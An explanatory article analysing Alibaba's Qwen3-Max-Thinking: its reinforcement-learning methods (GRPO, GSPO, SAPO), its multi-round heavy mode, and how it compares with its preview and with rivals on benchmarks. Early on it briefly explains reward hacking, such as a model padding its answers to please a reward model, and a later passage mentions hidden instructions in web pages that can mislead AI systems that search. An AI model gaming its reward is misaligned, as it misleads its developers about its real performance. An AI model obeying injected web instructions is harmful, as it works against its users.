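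With model-based feedback, another model scores the answer. The Qwen team did this in two ways:

- The scoring model receives a reference answer. Suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed, and the reference says that wind made the deck twist until it broke. A correct explanation could use completely different words, so a program that compares text would reject it. A language model can recognise that the two mean the same.
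- The scoring model has no reference answer. For a request such as a letter of condolence, there isn't one right answer. The team trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and it gives each new answer a single number.

The main danger of model-based feedback is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. For example, if the reward model scores long answers slightly higher, training can make every answer longer. Rule-based scores are less prone to this, but they only work for tasks with a checkable result.

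### How the model could learn to choose a tool

Fine-tuning on tool use trains a model on example conversations in which an assistant calls a tool, receives the result and continues. The model learns to write a valid search request or program. It may still call tools at the wrong times, because copying examples doesn't teach it which questions it can answer without a tool.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to use each tool. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question about last night's football results. Two answer from memory and are wrong, while the other two search the web and are right. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, including their decision to search. On a question about a 44-digit number, the attempts that run code would tend to succeed, so training would reinforce running code. After many such tasks, the model has learned which questions call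 for which tool without anyone writing a rule for it.

The team trained the smaller Qwen3 models on whole multi-step tasks, with real responses from the tools. Alibaba probably did something similar for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but it hasn't described the tasks or said whether the model lost points for unnecessary tool calls. If only the final answer counts, an attempt that searches the web for the capital of France scores the same as one that answers directly.

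Training on "diverse tasks" may have been important too. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on tool use, its tool-use score rose from 57.9% to 66.3%, but its average score in four science subjects fell by 2.1 points. Mixing in other tasks is a natural way to prevent such losses.

### The four stages used for Qwen3

The largest of the smaller Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training:

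1. The team fine-tuned the model on a small set of long, correct solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. An earlier Qwen reasoning model wrote the solutions. The team removed those that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, as well as problems that a model could solve without reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning followed on just 3,995 difficult problems with checkable answers.
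3. The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers, so that users could switch thinking on and off. It also became possible to cut the reasoning short and still get an answer, which the team hadn't specifically trained the model to do.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, open-ended chat and tool use. This stage used both rule-based and model-based feedback.

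Alibaba's description of the final Qwen3-Max-Thinking fits this outline fairly well. The model has both thinking and non-thinking modes, and the second step of its tool training resembles the fourth stage. But the team doesn't always follow the same plan, and in July 2025 it released separate thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B. The order of stages for Qwen3-Max-Thinking could therefore have been different.

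A reasoning model can also change a lot between checkpoints. In the second stage, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 training steps.

### How GSPO works

The Qwen team used a method called GRPO for that run. In July 2025, it published a replacement, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). In the paper of the same name, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) say GSPO contributed to "the latest Qwen3 models" but don't mention Qwen3-Max, which came out about six weeks later.

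Both methods have the model answer each question several times and compare the scores. The advantage of an answer measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, and each score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely.

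If only one of the four answers is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question because no answer is better than the others. This is one reason to choose problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The second part of the method deals with answers that are slightly out of date. Generating long answers is slow, so developers produce a large batch and update the model several times, using a different part of the batch each time. After the first update, the remaining answers come from an older version of the model. Both methods therefore compare an answer's probability under the current version with its probability under the version that generated it.

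GRPO makes this comparison for each token. GSPO makes it once for the whole answer:

s = (probability of the answer now / probability when the model wrote it)^(1 / number of tokens)

The exponent corrects for length. If every token has become 0.1% more probable, a 1,000-token answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable, and a 10,000-token answer about 22,000 times as probable. With the exponent, s is 1.001 in both cases.

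GSPO multiplies each answer's advantage by s. It also uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the model. Once a good answer has become sufficiently more probable, or a bad one sufficiently less probable, it stops affecting training until the next batch. Zheng and colleagues set these limits on s at 1.0004 and 0.9997 in their experiments.

A four-token answer shows the difference between the two methods:

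| Token | Probability when written | Probability now | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

The four ratios multiply to 1.008, so the whole answer is almost exactly as probable as before, and s is 1.002. GSPO gives all four tokens this weight. GRPO would give the first token more than twice the weight of the second, or ignore the first completely if its ratio exceeded the limit. An answer this short would still fall outside GSPO's very narrow limits, but over thousands of tokens, ratios above and below 1 cancel out much better.

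### Why token ratios are unstable in a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts makes large swings in the token ratios more common, because each update can change which experts process a token. Zheng and colleagues measured this in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers. After one update, about 10% of the experts the router chose for the same text had changed. With eight experts per layer, that is about 38 of the 384 choices for each token.

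The old and new probabilities then come from partly different sub-networks. A token's ratio can jump even if the model has learned nothing relevant about that token, and with GRPO this noise builds up over long answers. Zheng and colleagues found that training could collapse so badly that returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings didn't help. The problem was worse in deeper models, so it is a serious concern for a model the size of Qwen3-Max.

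The team's earlier remedy, Routing Replay, records which experts the old version used and forces the new version to use the same ones when calculating the ratios. This works, but it takes extra memory and communication between GPUs, and it can prevent the model from making full use of its experts. GSPO trained the 30-billion-parameter model stably without Routing Replay. With the same amount of computation, it also got better benchmark results than GRPO with Routing Replay.

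*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), an outside study, raises doubts about why GSPO works. In an experiment on a Qwen3 model of the same size, the researchers kept GSPO's clipping but stopped multiplying the advantages by s, and the model learned at almost the same rate. Most of GSPO's benefit may therefore come from the clipping, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

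### Why the algorithm may not have been GSPO

Alibaba hasn't named the algorithm it used to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking. GSPO is plausible, but the Qwen team had published two alternatives by January.

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, criticised GSPO because it can discard an entire answer when a few tokens have changed a lot, even though many of the others are still useful. Their method, SAPO, gradually reduces the influence of those few tokens and keeps the rest. In their tests, it trained stably for longer than GSPO and reached higher scores, although all the methods could eventually become unstable. The team used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text.

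In December, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) returned to ratios for individual tokens in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They argued that these ratios can be used to approximate the ratio for the whole answer well as long as each one stays close to 1. For a two-token answer with ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, the true ratio is 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302, and adding the two changes to 1 gives nearly the same value, 1.03. If both ratios are 1.5, the true value is 2.25, but the approximation gives 2.

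The practical problem is keeping the ratios close to 1. Zheng and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours to test ways of doing this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When they used each batch for several updates, training collapsed early unless they applied both clipping and Routing Replay. In July, the team had presented GSPO as a way to do without Routing Replay, so its views on the best method were still changing while Qwen3-Max-Thinking was in training.

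The December paper is also the only one of the three to mention Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but just as a source of training examples. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small experimental model on solutions from its preview version, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or gpt-oss-120b, then trained them all with long reinforcement learning. The copies ended up with similar scores, which suggests that stable reinforcement learning can matter more than the examples a model starts from. The result doesn't show how much Qwen3-Max-Thinking itself gained from such training.

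These experiments also matter for interpreting the perfect scores, because the researchers compared training methods by testing models on AIME 24, AIME 25 and HMMT 25. The Qwen team may therefore have gradually fitted its methods to those contests. There is no evidence of how much this affected Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

### What changed in the API

Alibaba's developer documentation records some differences between versions but is a poor guide to what changed after the preview. According to the January entry in Alibaba Cloud's change log, the final version merges thinking and non-thinking modes and performs significantly better overall. The entry compares it with the September snapshot, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, which had no thinking mode.

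The preview already had a thinking switch, and Alibaba Cloud's guide to thinking mode lists it alongside `qwen3-max` and the January snapshot. Thinking is off by default in all three, so the final version answers directly unless a developer turns thinking on.

It is unclear whether the preview's two modes, which Alibaba released two months apart, were one model. The switch between them could have sent requests to two different sets of parameters without users noticing. If so, merging the modes was a change in the final version, and would probably have required training like the third Qwen3 stage.

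The changes to the tools are clearer. The preview's code interpreter worked only in the Beijing region, but the January log entry for the international service lists the interpreter and two web tools for the final version. The log doesn't list Qwen Chat's memory tool, so the model's tools can differ between the chat site and the API.

By April 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Models* classed the whole Qwen3-Max line as legacy and no longer recommended it for new projects. Its table lists thinking and built-in tools as supported for every version, including the September snapshot. This conflicts with the earlier documentation, so either Alibaba changed the service later or the table is wrong.

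### No technical report or safety evaluation

Alibaba appears not to have published a technical report on Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its January post, the company asks researchers who cite the model to cite the post itself. By comparison, the report on the smaller Qwen3 models gives the number of training problems, the filtering rules and the types of reward.

There also seems to be no published safety evaluation. None of the 19 benchmarks in the January post tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The three tests under the heading "Instruction Following & Alignment" measure how well the model follows instructions and how much a judge likes its answers. Alibaba says that search and memory reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but gives no figures.

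The lack of safety results matters more for the final version than for a plain chat model because the final version searches the web without being told to, and web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to mislead AI systems that read them. Alibaba may have tested for this internally, but outsiders have no results to check.

Alibaba continued to disclose little about later models in the line. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists that model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

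## How does the final version use extra computation when it answers?

The simplest way for the final version to use more computation on an answer is to reason for longer, up to its limit of 81,920 tokens. In heavy mode, the model makes several attempts at a question, condenses them into notes and tries again using those notes. In Alibaba's tests, heavy mode scored 5 to 9 points higher than an ordinary run. A single round of parallel attempts produced more than half of that gain on four of the five benchmarks.

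### How the rounds work

Alibaba Cloud describes heavy mode in one paragraph of its January post. The process seems to be:

1. The model makes a limited number of separate attempts at the question.
2. A step that Alibaba calls "take-experience" distils the main insights from those attempts.
3. The model starts a new round with these insights. It can skip conclusions it has already reached and concentrate on what is still uncertain.
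4. After one or more further rounds, the system gives a final answer. Alibaba doesn't say how it gets one answer out of the last round.

The AIME problem about 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 shows how this could help. If three of four attempts count (0, 0) twice, a majority vote would reject the one right answer. Good notes would show that all four attempts found the same two groups of solutions and differed only on whether the groups overlap. The second round can then start with that question, which is easy to settle.

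The model's parameters don't change, so this isn't training, and the notes presumably last only until the question is answered. Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) says the mechanism lets the model use "prior inference results", which is accurate if that means earlier attempts at the same question. VentureBeat says the model can also recognise a failing line of reasoning without following it to the end, but Alibaba's description doesn't include this. Notes can help a later round avoid a failed approach, but only after an earlier attempt has used tokens on it.

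### Why more parallel attempts repeat work

Parallel attempts have no access to each other's work, so each one starts from scratch. If a solution needs 10,000 tokens of routine algebra before the hard step, eight attempts use 80,000 tokens on the same algebra and may then all get stuck in the same place. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that parallel sampling relies on diverse attempts.

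The number of attempts needed also grows quickly as problems get harder. A problem the model solves one time in ten takes ten attempts on average, and one it solves one time in a thousand takes a thousand. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often needs exponentially more computation, so scores level off at any practical budget. Voting makes this worse because it discards a right answer that turns up only once.

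*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun and two universities, measured this on HMMT 25 using an 8-billion-parameter model built on one of the small Qwen3 models. A single attempt scored 75.4% on average.

| Attempts in the vote | Tokens per problem | HMMT 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 193,000 | 82.3% |
| 16 | 773,000 | 85.9% |
| 64 | 3.1 million | 85.1% |
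| 256 | 12.4 million | 84.7% |

Going from 16 attempts to 256 used 16 times as many tokens, and the score fell slightly.

### Why a summary works better than full transcripts

To see what Alibaba means by using the context more efficiently, suppose each attempt takes 30,000 tokens. One round of eight attempts and two rounds of four both use 240,000 tokens of reasoning, but with two rounds, the later attempts can build on the earlier ones. They can read either the four full transcripts, totaling 120,000 tokens, or a summary of, say, 1,000 tokens.

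| | One round of eight | Two rounds of four, with summary | Two rounds of four, with transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Earlier work that each later attempt reads | – | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| Cost at Alibaba's international prices | $1.44 | $1.75 | $3.31 |

Writing the summary adds about 30 cents, nearly all of it for one pass through the four transcripts. If the four later attempts get the transcripts instead, each has to read all 120,000 tokens. These long requests also fall into a higher price band, which doubles the price of the second round's output.

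The transcripts would fill almost half of the model's 262,144-token window. In a third round, the model would have to read 240,000 tokens, leaving about 22,000 for new reasoning, less than one attempt needs. With summaries, the number of rounds hardly affects the space available.

Long transcripts can also make the answers worse. When Hu and colleagues passed along full transcripts in their PaCoRe tests, accuracy fell as they added computation, but it kept rising when they passed along short messages instead.

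The disadvantage of rounds is that they take longer. Eight attempts can run in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for one. Two rounds have to run one after the other, which takes at least twice as long, plus the time to write the summary. Alibaba compared the two methods only by the number of tokens they used.

### Two published methods that carry notes forward

The closest published match to Alibaba's description is Parallel-Distill-Refine, a method that *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) presented three months before heavy mode. Most of the researchers worked at Meta. In each round, the model writes several drafts, then a summary of limited length that can list agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open subgoals. In the next round, the model sees only the question and this summary. One configuration used 16 drafts in the first round,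 8 in the second and 4 in the third.

Accuracy depends heavily on what goes into the notes. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 83.5% on AIME 25 when given a summary of all the drafts, but 72.1% when given two drafts chosen at random. When Madaan and colleagues deliberately passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped more for o3-mini than for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was apparently better at noticing mistakes. A mistake in the notes can mislead the whole next round, a risk that parallel sampling avoids because a mistake in one attempt doesn't affect the others.

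PaCoRe uses simpler notes, passing only the conclusion of each attempt, without the reasoning, to the next round. With a round of 32 attempts, then a round of four, then one final answer, it scored 94.5% on HMMT 25, slightly above the 93.2% that the researchers measured for GPT-5. It used about 1.8 million tokens per problem, 37 times as many as a single attempt by the original model.

That is nearly nine points better than the best result from voting, but the gap includes the effect of extra training, because the votes came from the model before Hu and colleagues trained it to combine conclusions. For that training, they chose problems on which most of the earlier conclusions were wrong, so that the model couldn't succeed by going with the majority.

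Madaan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% on AIME 25 with one long chain of reasoning and 65.8% with Parallel-Distill-Refine. After further training that included the method, it reached 70.4%. Rounds with notes can therefore help a model that hasn't been trained to use them, and such training helps further. Alibaba hasn't said whether it trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking to use take-experience.

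The two papers reach different conclusions about how to divide a budget between attempts and rounds. Hu and colleagues found that parallel attempts used computation more effectively than the same number of sequential attempts. Madaan and colleagues found that repeatedly improving a single draft was the most efficient approach when they counted every token, including those in discarded drafts. It was also much slower, taking 17 rounds on AIME 2024 to match Parallel-Distill-Refine with the same total of 442,000 tokens. Alibaba's decision to limit the number of attempts and add rounds is reasonable, but there is no agreed best split.

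### What heavy mode added in Alibaba's tests

Alibaba Cloud published heavy-mode scores for five benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the total gain parallel sampling had already delivered.

| Benchmark | Standard run | Parallel sampling | Multi-round | Share from parallel sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 54% |
| HLE | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 62% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 38% |
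| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 74% |
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 71% |

Only the improvement from parallel sampling to multiple rounds is evidence for Alibaba's new method, because those two used roughly the same number of tokens. That improvement was between 2.0 and 3.4 points. The larger improvement from the standard run to parallel sampling mostly shows the effect of using several times as much computation. VentureBeat reported that the method improved scores "without exploding token costs", which is true only in comparison with parallel sampling, since both use many more tokens than an ordinary answer.

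LiveCodeBench is the exception, because more of its gain comes from the extra rounds. A likely reason is that programs, like proofs, can't be combined by counting matching answers. In the PaCoRe tests, the 8-billion-parameter model also did not benefit from extra attempts on LiveCodeBench until Hu and colleagues trained it to combine them.

Alibaba gives no margins of error or number of runs. The 2.4-point gain on HLE is about 60 of the 2,500 questions, which would be a lot to get right by luck alone. Scores rose on all five benchmarks reported with extra computation, but Alibaba published ordinary scores for 19 and may have chosen the five that benefited most.

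The size of the advantage probably also depends on the computing budget. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on another Chinese reasoning model with a heavy mode, found that the mode's lead over voting grew as computation increased. If Alibaba gave parallel sampling so many attempts that its scores had levelled off, almost any sensible use of the same tokens would have done better. With a smaller budget, the extra rounds might have added less.

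The two HLE rows describe the same model, so they also allow a rough comparison between tools and extra computation. Tools raised the standard score from 30.2 to 49.8, a gain of 19.6 points, and heavy mode added another 8.5 points to reach 58.3. Tools therefore account for about 70% of the total gain.

### The problem with comparing 58.3

The most impressive number of the launch was the 58.3 on HLE with tools. 量子位 compared it with 45.5 for GPT-5.2-Thinking and 45.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and called it a new record. Those two scores come from Alibaba's table of standard runs, in which Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 49.8. Its lead over Gemini in similar conditions was therefore 4.0 points. The other 8.5 points of the apparent 12.5-point lead came from extra computation that only the Qwen model had. VentureBeat made the better choice and reported the 49.8.

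Two rivals had published scores for stronger settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists 50.0 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which costs 12 times as much per token as GPT-5.2 Thinking. In its heavy mode, Kimi scored 51.0 on the text-only questions.

| Model | HLE with tools, standard | HLE with tools, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking / Pro | 45.5 | 50.0 |
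| Kimi K2 Thinking | 44.9 | 51.0 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is still ahead in both columns, so it was probably very good at this kind of research task. It is uncertain how much better it was, because the companies used different search tools and different amounts of computation. Even the "standard" runs weren't equal, since OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting, which can use many tokens in a single attempt.

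量子位 reported that Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest score on IMO-AnswerBench, 91.5, with extra computation, but in standard runs it scored lower than GPT-5.2-Thinking and 0.1 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5.

Alibaba claimed that extra computation let the model surpass Gemini 3 Pro on "key reasoning benchmarks". In heavy mode, it beat Gemini on four of the five benchmarks and was a point behind on HLE without tools, though this comparison again uses Gemini's standard scores. GPT-5.2 Pro and heavy mode were nearly level on the two tests for which both companies published comparable scores. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2 on GPQA and 36.6 on HLE without tools, while heavy mode scored 92.8 and 36.5.

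### What Alibaba left out, and what users could do

Alibaba hasn't disclosed how many attempts heavy mode makes in each round, how many rounds it runs, how long the notes are or what an answer costs. The LongCat report describes the details of heavy modes in leading models as "largely undisclosed", but some developers have published the basics. Kimi's eight parallel attempts use eight times the usual computation, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models With New Techniques*. The PaCoRe team released its model, training data and software.

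Token counts also leave out the cost of web searches. VentureBeat lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches for the final version. If each of the eight attempts in the hypothetical budget made 20 searches, the searches would add $1.60, about as much as all the reasoning costs.

Users don't seem to have been able to turn on heavy mode at launch. The January post says that automatic tool use was available in Qwen Chat, but doesn't say the same of heavy mode. Its sample API code only turns thinking on. Alibaba Cloud's news article on the launch also mentions only tool use as something people could try. A later Qwen developer guide describes a second setting, `thinking_budget`, which limits the number of thinking tokens. It can make one chain of reasoning shorter or longer, but it doesn't start new attempts or rounds.

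Developers could build something similar. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, the API returns the model's reasoning separately from its answer. A program could therefore send a question four times, ask the model to summarise the results and send the question again with the summary. In the invented budget, this would cost about $1.75 per question. Alibaba has also not published its instructions for writing the notes, so the results might differ considerably from its own.

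## How much better is the final version than the preview?

The final version did clearly better than the Thinking preview in Artificial Analysis's tests, scoring 40 on the firm's Intelligence Index compared with the preview's 32. It also wrote nearly three times as many tokens, so longer reasoning may explain part of the improvement. The firm published this comparison on 29 January 2026, three days after the launch. No other tester appears to have compared the two versions directly on such a wide range of tasks.

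### What the Intelligence Index measures

Version 4.0 of the index, in use that month, averages ten tests across four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work), τ²-Bench Telecom (technical support conversations) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) |
| Scientific reasoning | HLE, GPQA Diamond, CritPt (research-level physics problems) |
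| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), IFBench (following instructions), AA-LCR (questions about long documents) |

Artificial Analysis had introduced version 4.0 earlier in January. VentureBeat reported that the firm had dropped three older tests that no longer separated the best models. One of them was AIME 25, on which Alibaba had announced a perfect score four months earlier. The new tests are harder, so the top scores fell from 73 to about 50. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. Alibaba's gap to the leader therefore shrank from 19 points with the preview to 11 with the final version.

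From running the same tests many times on certain models, the firm estimates that the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either way, so variation between runs can't explain an eight-point gain. The estimate doesn't cover the choice of tests, and a different ten could have given a larger or smaller gain.

Artificial Analysis scores single attempts and averages them when it repeats a test, so neither version could benefit from voting or heavy mode. When a task needs tools, the firm's own software gives every model the same ones. That leaves better training and longer reasoning as explanations for the improvement.

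### Where the eight points came from

| | Thinking preview | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 32 | 40 |
| HLE, without tools | 12% | 26% |
| IFBench | 54% | 71% |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.6% | 86.1% |
| Coding index | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 958 | 1170 |

The GPQA and coding figures come from LLMBase, a site that collects benchmark results. Its *Qwen3 Max Thinking vs Qwen3 Max* has the figures for the final version, and another comparison on the site has those for the preview, along with the preview's exact HLE score. LLMBase is a second-hand source that seems to copy these figures from Artificial Analysis, since its other figures for the preview match that firm's.

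Artificial Analysis uses 2,158 questions from HLE, and the final version answered about 300 more of them correctly than the preview did. IFBench has 294 requests with precise conditions, such as a required format or word count, and a program checks whether each answer meets them. The final version met them on about 50 more requests than the preview did.

GDPval-AA is the closest of the ten tests to ordinary office work. Its tasks come from an OpenAI dataset covering 44 occupations. The model can run commands on a computer and browse the web, and it has to produce the documents, slides or spreadsheets that a professional would hand in. A judge model, at that time Gemini 3 Pro, then compares unlabelled work from two models, and the firm turns the results into Elo scores like those on LMArena. The final version leads the preview by 212 points, which under the Elo formula means the judge should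 rate its work higher about 77% of the time.

This is much larger than the 17-point gap between first and tenth place on LMArena in October. But a language model's judgment is only a proxy for an employer's, and a single model can consistently favor certain layouts or phrasing. The firm later switched to a panel of three models.

Artificial Analysis attributes most of the gain to general reasoning and instruction following, citing HLE and IFBench, though at least two of the eight points must have come from other tests. AA-Omniscience makes up half of the General category, so IFBench can't count for more than 12.5% of the index, and its 17-point gain can't have added more than about two points. HLE's 14-point gain would have added 3.5 if HLE were the only test in its category, which it isn't. Coding alone contributed about 1.5 points, if the category uses the same average as the coding index.

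### What −34 on AA-Omniscience means

The final version did badly on factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe in detail, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer that an expert might know. The model gets no tools, and its instructions tell it to decline if it isn't confident. The score is:

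100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly right answers and refusals count as zero. The scale runs from −100, for a model that is always wrong, to 100, for one that is always right.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly (88% of the remaining 46%) and scored 13. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 43% right, but its hallucination rate was 58%, so it answered about 33% wrongly. It scored 10, close to Gemini despite fewer correct answers, because it also gave fewer wrong ones.

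The final version scored −34, so its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 34% of all the questions. It got at most 33% right, which would mean it got the other 67% wrong and declined none. If it declined 16%, for example, it got 25% right and 59% wrong.

Negative scores were normal at the time, with only five models above zero in January. But Artificial Analysis found that three Chinese rivals did better, including Kimi K2.5 with −11. The firm didn't publish the preview's score in the same post, so it is unclear whether the final version had improved. The test measured the model without web search, so users of Qwen Chat, where the model can search, may see fewer such mistakes.

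### How it compared with other Chinese models

| Model | Index | HLE | IFBench | GDPval-AA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 47 | – | 70% | 1316 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 22% | – | 1186 | −23 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z AI) | 42 | 25% | 68% | 1192 | – |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, final version | 40 | 26% | 71% | 1170 | −34 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 40 | 22% | – | 1074 | −30 |

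Qwen3-Max-Thinking was strongest on difficult questions and precise instructions. On office work, it was about level with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, since a model with a lead of 16 or 22 points is expected to win only 52% or 53% of comparisons. Kimi K2.5 was well ahead, and the judge would be expected to prefer its work to Qwen's about 70% of the time.

The older Qwen3-235B-A22B reasoning model scored 29 on the index. The preview, a much larger model, scored only three points higher, while the final version scored 11 points higher. Much of the improvement that users might have expected from the larger model therefore came only in January.

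These numbers are comparable only within version 4.0 of the index. Later in 2026, the unchanged model scored 21 on a harder version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3 Max Thinking*.

### Better training or longer reasoning?

Alibaba credits the final version's performance largely to reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning also seems to have played a part, since the preview generated 30 million output tokens to complete the index and the final version generated 86 million, of which 79 million were reasoning. The extra 56 million tokens cost $336 at Alibaba's lowest international price.

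Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* has figures for Qwen3-Max-Instruct on the same version of the index, which makes a comparison of three models possible:

| Model | Output tokens | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Instruct | 13 million | 31 |
| Thinking preview | 30 million | 32 |
| Final version | 86 million | 40 |

The preview reasoned at length, writing more than twice as many tokens as Qwen3-Max-Instruct, but scored just one point higher on this index. The final version scored eight points higher than the preview, using 2.9 times as many tokens. The score rose by about 0.8 points per doubling of tokens from Instruct to the preview, and by about 5 from the preview to the final version.

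Extra tokens usually bring smaller and smaller gains, as the voting results on HMMT 25 showed. The second step brought a much larger gain than the first, so extra tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the final version probably also reasoned better. This argument is rough because the three models differ in more than output length, but results from other companies' models support it. Kimi K2.5 generated 89 million tokens, almost the same as Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and scored seven points higher. GLM-4.7 generated 167 million and scored only two points higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

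Training may have caused the longer reasoning. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows, and in Alibaba's February list that limit was the same for both versions. Below the limit, a model keeps reasoning until it generates the token that ends the chain, and training determines when it is likely to do so. If attempts in which the model checks its work are right more often than attempts in which it stops early, reinforcement learning will make the longer attempts more common, even if nobody has set a target length. Alibaba hasn't said whether this happened. It could also have changed a default setting on its servers between the two tests.

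Even if training caused both changes, they affect users differently. A model that reasons better in the same number of tokens gives better answers at the same price, while one that improves by reasoning for longer costs more to use and takes more time to answer.

A test with equal token budgets could separate the effect of longer output from that of better use of each token. A tester could lower Alibaba's `thinking_budget` limit until the final version wrote about 30 million tokens over the whole index. If the score fell to 32, the extra length would account for the entire eight-point gain. If it fell only to 38, length would account for two points and better use of each token for the other six.

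The limit could make the final version look worse than it is, because a model that has learned to reason at length may do poorly when the software cuts its reasoning short. A second test could avoid this by giving the preview more computation instead. Raising the preview's limit might not help, since the model may stop long before reaching it, but three attempts at each question would use about 90 million tokens. On tests with short answers, the tester could choose the preview's answer by a vote among its attempts and compare it with the final version's answer from one attempt.

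Nobody seems to have published either test. Because the weights are closed, outsiders can run the tests only while Alibaba keeps the preview available.

### Alibaba's table of 19 benchmarks

Alibaba Cloud's January post includes a table comparing the final version with GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The table has no column for the Thinking preview, so it can't show how much the model improved. It is more useful for judging the claim that performance was "comparable to leading models".

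The final version has the highest score in four of the 19 rows:

- C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, where it scored 93.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 93.4.
- The November 2025 round of HMMT, for which the table has no scores for GPT-5.2-Thinking or Claude Opus 4.5.
- HLE with tools, where it scored 49.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 45.8.
- Arena-Hard v2, where it scored 90.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 81.7.

The lead on Arena-Hard v2 is the largest, but it says little about reasoning, since the non-reasoning Qwen3-Max-Preview had already scored 86.1 in September.

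Counting the rows in which the final version beat each rival gives a more balanced picture:

| Rival | Rows with scores for both | Final version higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 18 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 17 |

The final version lost to the three American models more often than it beat them, though many of the gaps were small. "Comparable" is a fair description of most rows, but it fits the tool-use tests less well. Alibaba promoted the model for its ability to choose tools by itself, yet it scored only 40.9 on Vita Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56.3, and 28.7 on Deep Planning, where GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 44.6.

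The DeepSeek row is the most surprising, because Alibaba's model won 17 of 19 comparisons with DeepSeek V3.2 but scored two points lower on the Intelligence Index. Both results can be right, since the two sets of tests only partly overlap and a company's choice of benchmarks can favor its model even when every score is accurate. Alibaba's table leaves out GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience, and DeepSeek did better on both.

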